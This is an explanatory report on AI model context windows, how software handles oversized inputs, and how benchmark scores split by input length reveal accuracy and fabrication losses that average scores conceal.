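# How reliable AI models are near the limits of what they can take in

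## Capacity limits and the operating range of a model

A capacity limit is the most that an AI model can take in, hold or put out at once. A language model, which generates text by predicting it piece by piece, has a maximum input length, and a program that finds objects in photographs may have a maximum number of objects it can report. These limits follow from how developers designed and trained the model, and developers usually publish them. Even within a published limit, a model may become less reliable as its inputs grow. A language model, for example, may answer well on short documents but make many errors on long ones. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test items developers use to compare models, often miss this because the result is usually one average over all items, few of which are large.

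Google's developer guide *Long context* attributes much of what early language models could not do in practice to the small amount of text they could take in. It adds that this limit led to the rapid adoption of retrieval, in which software searches a collection and passes only the matching passages to the model. Users can now put a long book or a mid-sized codebase into a single request. Fewer inputs now fail outright, and more are short enough for the model to accept but long enough that it may handle them badly.

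### Tokens, context windows and output limits

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the letter "z" and the word "cat" as examples of single tokens; a long word takes several. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. The ratio varies with the language and the kind of text, and program code and English prose of the same length can have quite different token counts. Counting tokens with the developer's own tool is therefore the dependable way to measure an input.

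The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model's developer says it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, and the response itself takes up part of it. So do the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model can use, the results those tools return, attached images and documents, and the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. In a conversation, each new request also includes the whole earlier exchange, so the input grows with every turn.

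A second figure, the output limit, caps the number of tokens in one response. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its reference page for developers, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. The input and output maxima add up to the window, so even the largest permitted input leaves room for a full-length response. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, rounds the window to 1M tokens and equates that with about 1,500 A4 pages. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The software directory TrustList gives the same three limits for the successor in its entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

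Other developers have settled on similar windows but divide them differently. The four latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* each have a window of 1M tokens, five times that of some older Claude models still on the list. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can output up to a million tokens, but its input, reasoning and answer all share one window of about that size, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. A user who gives Argon 900,000 tokens of documents therefore cannot also get a million-token answer. Google's earlier models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens, according to Kumari (2026) in *From coding to cyber defence*.

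| Model | Context window (tokens) | Largest output (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1M | 128K | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200K | 32K | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | up to 1,048,576, less the input | 杨 |

A product's context window can differ from that of the model it is built on. AI Toolbox, a third-party site, reports that Google's Gemini app gives users 32K tokens without a paid plan, 128K on the cheapest plan and 1M on the two more expensive ones, although the underlying models can all process about a million. Android Authority criticised Google for not being fully open about this gap. Documentation can also be wrong. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a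 user reported that a robotics model had a documented input limit of 1,048,576 tokens but its interface rejected anything above 131,072, an eighth of that. The user queried the programming interface for the model's input limit, and it returned the lower figure. This is one user's account of a preview model, but running the same check is a sensible habit. Anthropic's interface offers a similar query.

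### How a model reads its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector through a series of layers. The central step in each layer is attention, in which the model scores how relevant the information in each earlier token, and in the token itself, is to the token being processed. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the information from all those tokens. For example, when the model processes "it" in the sentence "Maria lent Tom her umbrella, and the next day he returned it", a well-trained layer can give "umbrella" a large weight, so that the vector for "it" comes to contain information about an umbrella. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict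 the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Attention scores alone carry no information about word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens, so a model needs to know each token's position to tell them apart. Position encoding supplies this information. Some early transformers used a table with one learned vector for each position. The table in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1,024 rows, so the model had no way to represent the position of a 1,025th token. Many newer models instead use a rule that rotates parts of each token's vector by an angle that grows with its position, so that the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. This rule gives a value for any position, but the model has learned to work only with the distances that occurred in its training texts. Developers therefore have reason to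 set the context window no wider than training and testing support.

Computation and memory also limit the context window. If every token attends to all earlier ones, each set of attention computations requires about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of 1M tokens. The model must also store vectors for all the tokens it has read, so memory use grows with the text's length. Some designs reduce computation by limiting certain layers to nearby tokens.

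A recurrent model reads one token at a time, uses it to update a memory of fixed size, and then discards it. The design sets no maximum input length, because the model has no table of positions to run out of and each further token takes the same amount of computation. But the memory cannot retain everything, so the model has to compress or overwrite what is already there to store something new. When a transformer reaches the last page of a document, it can still draw on the stored vectors of the first page, whereas a recurrent model has only what survived in its memory. Several recent designs combine recurrent layers with attention layers and have some of the strengths and limits of each.

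A model's design can limit other quantities besides text length. Some image detectors have a fixed number of object slots, 100 in one well-known design, and cannot report more objects than that. Search systems often represent each document as a single vector with a fixed count of numbers, whether the document is a paragraph or a book. Output limits also rule out some tasks, since a model that can write at most 128,000 tokens per response cannot copy out a 300,000-token file in one response. Some limits come from the service around the model. Anthropic accepts at most 600 images or PDF pages per request to its models with 1M-token windows, and a batch of large files may exceed the maximum request size before it fills the window.

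"Load" here means how much a model must handle at once in a task, measured in tokens, items, objects or instructions. Developers publish the number of tokens a model can read, but the tables above contain no figure for how many simultaneous instructions it can follow or how many list entries it can count. For these loads, testing is the only way to find the point at which performance drops.

### Hard limits, soft limits and utilisation

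A model cannot process inputs beyond a hard limit, while beyond a soft limit it still processes them but performs worse. GPT-6 Astra's maximum of 922,000 input tokens is a hard limit, as is the number of slots in an object detector. A recurrent model has no hard limit on input length but can still have a severe soft one. A developer can publish a hard limit as a single number, but where a soft limit falls depends on the task and on how many errors the user will accept. For example, a model might find a named clause in an 800K-token archive but fail to reconcile the figures in a document a tenth as long.

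Some input-length thresholds are set by pricing. OpenAI charges twice the normal input rate and one and a half times the normal output rate for the whole of any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. This gives customers a reason to keep inputs short, but it is not evidence that the model becomes less accurate at that threshold.

To compare models with different limits, it helps to express the size of an input as a share of the limit. This share is the utilisation:

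utilisation = size of the input ÷ capacity limit

An input of 600K tokens in a 1M-token window has a utilisation of 0.6. Utilisation ranges from 0 for an empty window to 1 for a full one. The same calculation works for other loads, so a detector with 100 slots has a utilisation of 0.6 when a picture contains 60 objects.

Utilisation depends on which limit is used as the denominator. For GPT-6 Astra, 600,000 tokens is 0.57 of the full context window and 0.65 of the maximum input, so a reported utilisation should specify the limit used. The discrepancy is larger when the documented limit differs from the one the software enforces. An input of 125,000 tokens to the robotics model in the forum post would have a utilisation of 0.12 by the documented limit and 0.95 by the enforced one. Utilisation also doesn't show the absolute size of the input. A utilisation of 0.6 means 120,000 tokens for a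 model with a 200K window and 600,000 for a model with a 1M window, and the two inputs may not be equally hard, so comparing models requires both the utilisation and the token count.

The operating range is the set of input sizes or loads over which people use a model, or over which someone claims that it works. Suppose a law firm uses a model with a 1M-token window to check contracts of 5,000 to 300,000 tokens. The operating range is then 0.005 to 0.3 in utilisation, and a test on 10,000-token contracts is little evidence of how the model performs at the upper end. The range in use can drift without anyone deciding to change it, for example when staff start attaching correspondence to each contract. The range that matters includes all the tokens that count toward the window, not only those in the document the user has in mind.

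### What software does with an input that is too large

When an input exceeds a hard limit, or is about to, the software around the model has three main options.

Refusal means returning an error without processing any of the input. Anthropic's interface does this for every model when the input alone exceeds the context window, with the message "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the input plus the longest answer requested would not, the interface rejects the request for older models and accepts it from Claude 4.5 onwards. If the answer then reaches the end of the window, generation stops and the interface returns a code giving the reason. A program that ignores the code could pass on an unfinished answer as a finished one.

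Truncation means cutting the input until it fits. CloudBase's *Context Management*, the guide to a cloud service for running models, describes a setting that lets developers choose between refusal and truncation. By default, the service returns an error. The other option discards the earliest messages of a conversation until the rest fits. Anthropic also notes that chat products such as its own claude.ai can drop the oldest material first. The model then answers from what is left, and the user may see no sign that anything was removed.

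Compaction replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so that work can continue within the context window. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes two ways to do this. A developer can send a full context window to a dedicated service and receive a shorter one, or set a threshold above which OpenAI's server condenses the session automatically, carrying the important earlier state forward in fewer tokens. The sample code sets this threshold at 200,000 tokens. The condensed item is encrypted, so a developer cannot inspect it to see what it kept. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model, that each compaction can drop details such as why an attempted repair failed.

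Truncation and compaction make utilisation harder to measure. A session may have produced 3M tokens in total while the model never had more than 200,000 in its context at once. Utilisation as defined above stays low throughout, yet the model may no longer have the information the task requires.

### Accepting an input and using it correctly

A model's context window is the maximum input size it can process. A model may still fail to find the relevant passage in an input that fits, connect it with another one 400,000 tokens away or follow an instruction from the beginning. The rest of the evidence is needed to determine how long an input can be before the model stops using it correctly.

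Developers do not claim that a model's operating range extends to its capacity limit. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which it calls "context rot", and that choosing what goes into the context window matters as much as how much room there is. The warning gives the direction of the effect but includes no measurements of its size.

OpenAI's announcement includes results from a test called MRCR v2. In the version used, the model receives a long conversation containing eight near-identical requests and must reproduce the response to a particular one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, scored 91.5% on conversations of 256K to 512K tokens and 73.8% on those of 512K to 1M. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3% over the same two ranges. These are OpenAI's own results, each the best score at any reasoning setting. The task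 is artificial and the results cover only two ranges of length, so customers should not expect the same percentages on contracts or code. Still, the results show that two models can accept inputs of the same length and differ widely in how well they use them.

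## What an average score hides: benchmark results split by input size

Most benchmarks report a single average score that counts every item equally, so the most common kind of item has the most influence on it. If few of the items have long inputs, poor results on those items can lower the score only slightly.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose that the items of a benchmark fall into length bins, each covering a range of input lengths. Let w_b be the share of items in bin b, and A_b the model's accuracy on them. The aggregate score S is then

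S = Σ w_b A_b

where Σ means adding up the products w_b A_b for all the bins. The shares add up to 1, and S equals the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. If accuracy in one bin falls by d points, S falls by w_b × d points. A bin with 2% of the items can therefore change the aggregate by no more than 2 points, even if the model goes from answering all of them correctly to answering none.

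The table below gives an invented example with two models and four bins. The last column is model A's lead in each bin multiplied by the bin's share of items.

| Input length (tokens) | Share of items | Model A | Model B | Effect on A's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | 70% | 99% | 95% | +2.80 |
| 32K to 128K | 20% | 97% | 94% | +0.60 |
| 128K to 512K | 8% | 90% | 92% | −0.16 |
| 512K to 1M | 2% | 40% | 85% | −0.90 |
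| All items | 100% | 96.7% | 94.4% | +2.34 |

Model A's average score is 0.70 × 99 + 0.20 × 97 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 96.7, and the same calculation gives 94.4 for model B. Model A leads by 2.3 points overall but trails by 45 points on the largest inputs. Its 4-point lead on the shortest inputs affects the average about three times as much as that deficit, because the benchmark has 35 times as many of the shortest inputs as the largest.

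A customer whose inputs are longer would see a different ranking. If the other three bins keep their relative proportions, model B overtakes model A once the longest inputs make up about 7% of the total. At 20%, model B leads by 92.6% to 86.3%. An aggregate score therefore predicts accuracy in use well only when the mix of input lengths is similar to the benchmark's. Readers also can't work out the bin scores from S, since a model that scored 96.7% at every length would have the same aggregate as model A.

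### Retrieval by length: MRCR v2

MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution), the test behind the GPT-6 Astra scores in the previous section, is one of the few long-input tests for which developers publish results split by input size. It is a needle task, meaning that a model must find one or more planted items in a long text. Its eight near-identical requests might all ask for a poem on the same subject, and the model might have to reproduce the fourth poem. To do so, it must find the poems on that subject and work out which of the eight is the fourth.

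Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document of test results released with the model, specifies that the score is the mean match ratio. A match ratio measures how closely the model's text agrees with the correct text, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark averages it over all the conversations in a bin. Because a partly correct copy also earns credit, a score of 74% does not mean that the model got 74% of the conversations right.

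OpenAI published results for two of its models in all eight bins in April 2026, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Length of conversation (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4K to 8K | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 8K to 16K | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| 16K to 32K | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 32K to 64K | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 64K to 128K | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| 128K to 256K | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| 256K to 512K | 57.5% | 81.5% |
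| 512K to 1M | 36.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of the eight bins | 79.5% | 88.0% |

In the longest bin, GPT-5.4 scores 43 points below its mean and GPT-5.5 scores 14 points below. GPT-5.5 leads by 8.5 points on the mean but by 37 points in the longest bin. Up to 128K tokens the two models are nearly equal, with means of 92.5% for GPT-5.4 and 92.1% for GPT-5.5. A company that tested both only on inputs in that range would have found no reason to upgrade, and would not have learned that GPT-5.4 does much worse than GPT-5.5 on the longest inputs.

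Even a plain mean of the bins favours short inputs. Each bin covers lengths twice those of the bin before, so five of the eight lie below 128K tokens, about 13% of a 1M-token window. If each bin is weighted by the range of lengths it covers, the longest bin gets half of the total weight. GPT-5.4's average then drops from 79.5% to 53.6%, and GPT-5.5's from 88.0% to 79.2%.

Scores do not always fall as inputs get longer. GPT-5.5 did better at 128K to 256K than at 64K to 128K, and differences of a few points between neighbouring bins may be sampling error. But GPT-5.4's fall from 86.0% to 36.6% over the last three doublings of length is too large and too regular to be sampling error.

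OpenAI's September 2026 results show that a new model can improve at one input length and not at the next. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score at 256K to 512K rose from 81.5% to 91.5%, but the score at 512K to 1M barely changed, from 74.0% to 73.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored less than 4 points lower in the longer bin than in the shorter one. For a model with scores this even, an average over long bins hides very little, at least on this task. OpenAI published only these two bins in September, so a comparison across all eight is not possible.

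OpenAI ran these tests in a research environment that can differ slightly from the product customers use. The April scores all come from one high reasoning setting, whereas each September score is the best at any setting. Picking the best result afterwards somewhat overstates how well a model will perform for customers, who have to choose a setting in advance.

A model's score can vary by several points depending on who tests it. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-5.2 at 128K to 256K, while the independent testing site Context Arena measured 63.9%, according to the Opus 4.6 card. Gaps of 5 or 6 points between different companies' models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 37 points between two models that OpenAI tested in the same way is strong evidence.

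The same card includes Context Arena's results for two Google models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.4% at 128K to 256K and 24.5% at 512K to 1M. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, scored 58.5% and 32.6%. Both models' scores fell by close to half, and Flash scored higher than Pro at both lengths.

### Claude Opus 4.7: an upgrade with a lower retrieval score

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), called it a meaningful upgrade and noted that it beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks in Anthropic's own chart. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that engineers have checked are solvable, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%, according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*. Anthropic gave the same 87.6% figure when it released the next model,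 Opus 4.8, in May.

On MRCR v2, the new model did far worse than the old one.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% | +6.8 |
| MRCR v2, 128K to 256K | 91.9% | 59.2% | −32.7 |
| MRCR v2, 512K to 1M | 78.3% | 32.2% | −46.1 |

The MRCR figures for Opus 4.6 are from its system card, and those for Opus 4.7 are from OpenAI's April table. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, cites Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 as the source for the fall in the shorter bin, and the technology site Noqta cites it for the fall in the longer one. The reasoning setting is unlikely to explain a change this large, because Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and 76.0% in the longest bin at the two settings Anthropic ran.

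A customer who chose between the two models on the SWE-bench average would have upgraded, and for most programming work that was probably right. A customer whose work resembled MRCR, such as finding the correct version of a clause among many drafts of a contract, could have lost much more than the coding score suggested. Early users' reports also differed. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, quotes Michal Mucha, an AI engineer who reported that on his team's own six-part test, the model had the most consistent long-context performance of any the team had tested. This and the MRCR result can both be true if the team's documents contained few near-identical passages.

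Anthropic's Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote that the company had kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing the test out. His reasons were that MRCR stacks up distractors to trick the model, which he said isn't how people use long inputs, and that Anthropic cares more about applied work over long inputs than about finding items hidden in them. He recommended GraphWalks as a better test and said the model did very well on long-context code in Anthropic's internal use.

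This explains why Anthropic gives the result little weight, but not what change in the model caused it. The argument about distractors is only partly convincing. Eight nearly identical requests in one conversation are unusual, but near-duplicates are common in real collections of text, such as successive drafts, monthly reports on one template or copied functions in a codebase. Anthropic has published GraphWalks results for both models, so readers can check Cherny's claim about applied reasoning.

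### Reasoning by length: GraphWalks

A GraphWalks problem fills the context window with a directed graph, written as a list of one-way links between nodes. The nodes have meaningless names made of digits and letters, so a model cannot guess the links from general knowledge. The test has two kinds of question. In a "parents" question, the model must list every node that links to a given node, which requires a complete search for one name. In a breadth-first search (BFS) question, it must list every node exactly N steps from a starting node. This requires several rounds of searching, each of which depends on the results of the round before, so missing one link early on can remove a whole branch from the answer.

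The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed nodes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct nodes that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct answer has ten nodes and a model lists eight, of which six are right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

GraphWalks also provides a real case of an average that hid a fall. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a BFS score of 38.7% for Opus 4.6 under the label "1M". The problem set behind that label contained 100 problems of 256K tokens and 100 of 1,024K, so each length had a weight of one half. Anthropic also gave the score for the shorter problems alone, 61.1%. The weighted sum then yields the score x for the longer ones:

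0.5 × 61.1 + 0.5 × x = 38.7, so x = 16.3

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, splits the results by length for the first time and confirms the 16.3% figure. The BFS score of 58.6% that thezvi quotes from the Opus 4.7 card is also an average of two results, 76.9% and 40.3%.

The combined scores made one comparison between companies misleading. In its April table, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 58.5% on parents questions at 1M tokens, next to 72.0% for Opus 4.6. The 72.0% was Anthropic's average over both lengths, while OpenAI's figure covered only the long problems. Opus 4.6 scored 48.6% on those, so GPT-5.5 was about 10 points ahead, although the table showed it 13.5 points behind.

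The table below gives the scores split by length, from Anthropic's May card and, for GPT-5.4, from OpenAI's April table.

| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 9.4% | 82.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 16.3% | 95.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 40.3% | 93.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

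These results support part of Cherny's argument. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on three of the four measures, and the BFS score at 1M tokens rose from 16.3% to 40.3%. The newer model was better at following links through a long input but much worse at telling near-identical passages apart. A company that looked at only one of the two tests would have misjudged the other ability.

Reasoning scores usually fell more than retrieval scores as inputs grew. Between the bins at about 256K and about 1M tokens, GPT-5.5 lost 13.5 points on MRCR v2, 28.3 on BFS and 31.6 on parents questions. Opus 4.6 lost 17.0, 44.8 and 46.8 points at its highest reasoning setting, and Opus 4.7 lost 27.0, 36.6 and 37.0. GPT-5.4 is a partial exception, with losses of 42.7 points on MRCR v2, 53.1 on BFS and 38.4 on parents questions. Match ratios and F1 scores are different scales, so point losses on them are not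 exactly comparable. But BFS showed the largest or nearly the largest loss for all four models, as one would expect of a task where early mistakes carry forward.

The Claude and GPT rows should be compared with some caution. Anthropic changed the scoring rule because the published one gave no credit for correctly answering that no node qualified. It also reworded the BFS question to remove an ambiguity. OpenAI does not mention making the same changes. The long problems exceed the 1M-token limit of Anthropic's public interface, so Anthropic ran them on an internal setup, and customers cannot repeat the test.

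Published results no longer allow this kind of comparison for the newest models. OpenAI's September table for GPT-6 Astra includes MRCR v2 but not GraphWalks. Cherny had written that future Claude system cards would include GraphWalks. The May card for Opus 4.8 does, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes neither test. The only result it lists under long context is for ProgramBench, in which a model receives a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic scored 166 of these tasks over five episodes, each continuing from the code written so far with a fresh budget of up to 1M tokens. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden checks after the first episode and 93% after the fifth, while Opus 4.8 passed 80% and 90%.

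Anthropic argues that ProgramBench is close to what customers do and that its episodes cover lengths up to the full window. That makes it a more realistic test than a graph of random names. However, Anthropic published neither the share of episodes at each length (w_b) nor the scores by length (A_b). A model that worked well up to 300K tokens and poorly beyond could get the same 83% as one that worked equally well at every length.

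### Questions about documents: 35 open-weight models

The results so far come from artificial conversations and graphs, and mostly from the companies that sell the models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) covers a task closer to office work, answering questions about a set of documents. Roig, of the software company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) at input lengths of 32K, 128K and 200K tokens. The experiments used 172 billion tokens in total.

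The RIKER method starts with a database of invented facts. Software uses templates to write documents from the database and generates questions with known answers, so scoring needs no human or AI judge. Some questions ask for a fact in a single document. Others require combining several documents, for example by counting or adding. A third group asks about people or things that do not appear in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of wrong answers in this third group. Roig ran every model at four temperatures, settings that control how randomly each token is chosen, with eight runs per configuration. The accuracy figures below use each model's best temperature at each length.

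Roig tested 26 models at both 32K and 128K, and all but one were less accurate at 128K. The median loss was 10.4 points, with losses ranging from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that answered 24.8% of the questions correctly at 32K and 28.6% at 128K. Roig attributes the increase to noise.

The ranking also changed. GLM 4.5 fell from first at 32K (97.4%) to fourth at 128K (87.4%), while DeepSeek V3.1 rose from third to first. The changes were larger at 200K, as the following selection shows.

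| Model | Accuracy at 32K | Accuracy at 128K | Accuracy at 200K | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 72.2% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 78.0% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 71.1% |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 30B-A3B show the same pattern as the invented example. GLM 4.6's mean score is about a point higher, but its score at 200K is 28 points lower. Scores at two lengths are a poor basis for predicting accuracy at a third, longer one. GLM 4.6 was within about 2 points of Qwen3 Next at both 32K and 128K, but 45 points below it at 200K. GLM 4.7 lost the least of the models that declined between 32K and 128K, but lost another 26 points by 200K.

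Overall accuracy averages over kinds of question as well as input lengths, so it can hide differences between them. Accuracy fell most on questions that require combining documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on these questions fell from 93.1% at 32K to 60.7% at 200K, though it still answered 81.7% of single-document questions correctly at 200K. This agrees with the larger losses on GraphWalks than on MRCR v2. The drop on questions that combine documents may be partly because longer inputs contained more documents, which gave the model more items to count or add as well as more text to read.

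Fabrication rose steeply in some models as inputs grew. At the temperature that gave each model its lowest rate, GLM 4.6 invented an answer to 7.0% of the third group of questions at 32K and to 69.5% at 200K. Qwen3 Next rose only from 7.0% to 10.3%, the lowest rate of any model tested at 200K. Many users would notice an invented answer less easily than a missing one, because an invented name or figure looks like a real one.

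At longer lengths, some models also got stuck repeating text until they reached the output limit, which hardly happened at 32K. At 128K, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with temperature set to 0, which removes the randomness, and in 2% with temperature set to 1.

Roig's experiments used only English documents made from templates, and no one has independently repeated the study with another method. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini line. Roig also discloses that AI tools drafted most of the text and built the tables, which human researchers then checked. Some small inconsistencies remain, such as GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at 32K, which is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another, though both supposedly use its best temperature. Differences this small don't cast doubt on losses of 10 to 50 points.

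Averaging across models creates a larger problem. Roig tested 35 models at 32K, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K, because the others did not support the longer inputs. Many of the models that dropped out were small and weak. The table compares the mean accuracy of all models tested at each length with that of the 11 models tested at every length, both calculated from Roig's published scores.

| Models included | 32K | 128K | 200K |
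|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested at that length | 74.1% (35 models) | 62.9% (26 models) | 60.9% (11 models) |
| The same 11 models throughout | 84.8% | 73.0% | 60.9% |

The 11 models in the second row lost 12 points between 128K and 200K. The average in the first row fell only 2 points over the same range because weaker models dropped out, which raised the average at 200K and hid most of the decline. The median loss of 10.4 points doesn't have this problem, since Roig calculated it from the same 26 models at both lengths.

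Roig reports that no model's fabrication rate stayed below 10% at 200K, but this covers only the 11 models tested at that length. Five models had rates below 10% at 128K. Qwen3 Next was the only one of them that Roig also tested at 200K, where its rate exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rates at 32K and 128K, was not tested at 200K. The result is strong evidence that fabrication can become much more common in long inputs, but it does not show that every open-weight model of that generation would have exceeded 10% at 200K.

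## How metrics conditional on size or load are built

Scores split by input length show where a model gets worse, but they give a buyer several numbers for each model. Many researchers therefore reduce them to a single limit, the longest input on which a model still works well enough. They usually call this the effective context length or effective context window, but the term has no fixed meaning. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses it for the point beyond which a model's reasoning is worse than desirable, without quantifying "desirable". Other studies set a numerical standard, but these standards differ so much that the same results can give very different limits.

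The following invented results, for one model with a 1M-token window on one task, make the methods easier to compare. Here 1M means 1,024K, so each length is four times the one before.

| Input length | 4K | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 94% | 88% | 75% | 45% |

The mean is 79.6%, which is not close to the accuracy at either end.

### Accuracy per bin

The simplest conditional metric is A_b, the accuracy in each length bin, which the previous section used to build the aggregate score. OpenAI's MRCR v2 results have this form but use a match ratio instead of accuracy. Bin scores keep more information than any single limit, and readers can weight them to match their own inputs.

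*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an influential early benchmark from NVIDIA, showed how much a model's rank can depend on the weight given to each input length. The researchers tested 17 models at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, on 13 tasks with 500 generated items per task at each length. Some were needle tasks, and others required a model to trace a value through a chain of variables, find the most frequent words in a long list, or answer a question whose source paragraph lay among unrelated ones. The researchers then averaged each model's six scores twice, once with weights that rose steadily with length and once with weights that fell. Qwen2 72B ranked fourth when short inputs counted most and ninth when long inputs did, while the much smaller GLM4 9B moved from sixth to third. Newer models have since replaced all 17, so the scores are now of historical interest, but later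 studies still use the method.

Besides being numerous, bin scores are less certain than the overall average, because each bin contains only part of the test items. A wide bin can also hide a drop in performance within its range, just as an average over the whole benchmark can. For example, a single score for 512K to 1M tokens doesn't show whether errors were spread evenly across that range or occurred mostly above 900K.

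### The longest input above a fixed threshold

A second method sets a required accuracy T and looks for the longest tested input that meets it:

L_T = the largest tested length ℓ at which A(ℓ) ≥ T

With T = 85%, the invented model's limit is 64K, because it scores 88% there and 75% at 256K.

RULER sets the threshold at 85.6%, the score of Llama-2-7B at 4K tokens. Llama-2-7B is a small model with a 4K window, and Hsieh and colleagues treated its performance on a full window as satisfactory. All 17 models had claimed windows of at least 32K tokens, but only ten met the threshold at that length. GPT-4 had an effective length of 64K, half its claimed 128K. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model to stay above the threshold at every length tested, although the longest test was an eighth of its claimed 1M tokens.

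A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every model and suits a customer with an absolute requirement, such as a maximum error rate for extracted invoice totals. But a tiny difference near the threshold can halve or double a model's reported limit, as with two models in RULER.

| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 90.8% | 85.4% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 16K |
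| Phi3-medium | 91.1% | 86.8% | 78.6% | 46.1% | 32K |

GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32K by 0.2 points, so its effective length is 16K, half that of Phi3-medium. Yet it was 26 points more accurate than Phi3-medium at 128K. Interpolating between the tested lengths would put its limit at about 31K, which describes the result better than 16K does.

The definition also becomes ambiguous when scores don't fall steadily. *Haystack Engineering* (2025) used search software to build the surrounding text for needle tasks, and in one experiment GPT-5 had F1 scores of 75.0 at 32K, 73.0 at 64K and 75.2 at 128K. With a threshold of 75, the limit is 128K if it means the longest length that passes, but 32K if every shorter length must pass too. The stricter rule is safer for deployment, because a customer given a limit of 128K will also send 64K inputs.

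Accuracy can vary with the position of the evidence as well as with the length of the text. For its single-needle task, *Needle Threading* (2024) measured accuracy at different lengths and positions, drew a contour where accuracy equaled a chosen level, and took the shortest length on that contour as the model's limit. This limit applies wherever the needle is placed. RULER has one score per length and doesn't separate positions, so a model could pass at 32K and still be unreliable for facts in the middle of the text.

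### The longest input above a share of the model's own score

A fixed threshold can fail a model for reasons that have nothing to do with length. LWM, a 7B model in RULER with a claimed window of 1M tokens, scored 82.3% at 4K. Its effective length was therefore "less than 4K", even though the test had not yet given it a long input. To separate the effect of length from general skill at the task, a researcher can compare each model with its own score B on short inputs:

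L_p = the largest tested length ℓ at which A(ℓ) ≥ p × B

For the invented model, B is 96%. If the standard is 75% of B, or 72%, the limit is 256K, where the model scores 75%. Raising the standard to 85% of B, or 81.6%, lowers the limit to 64K.

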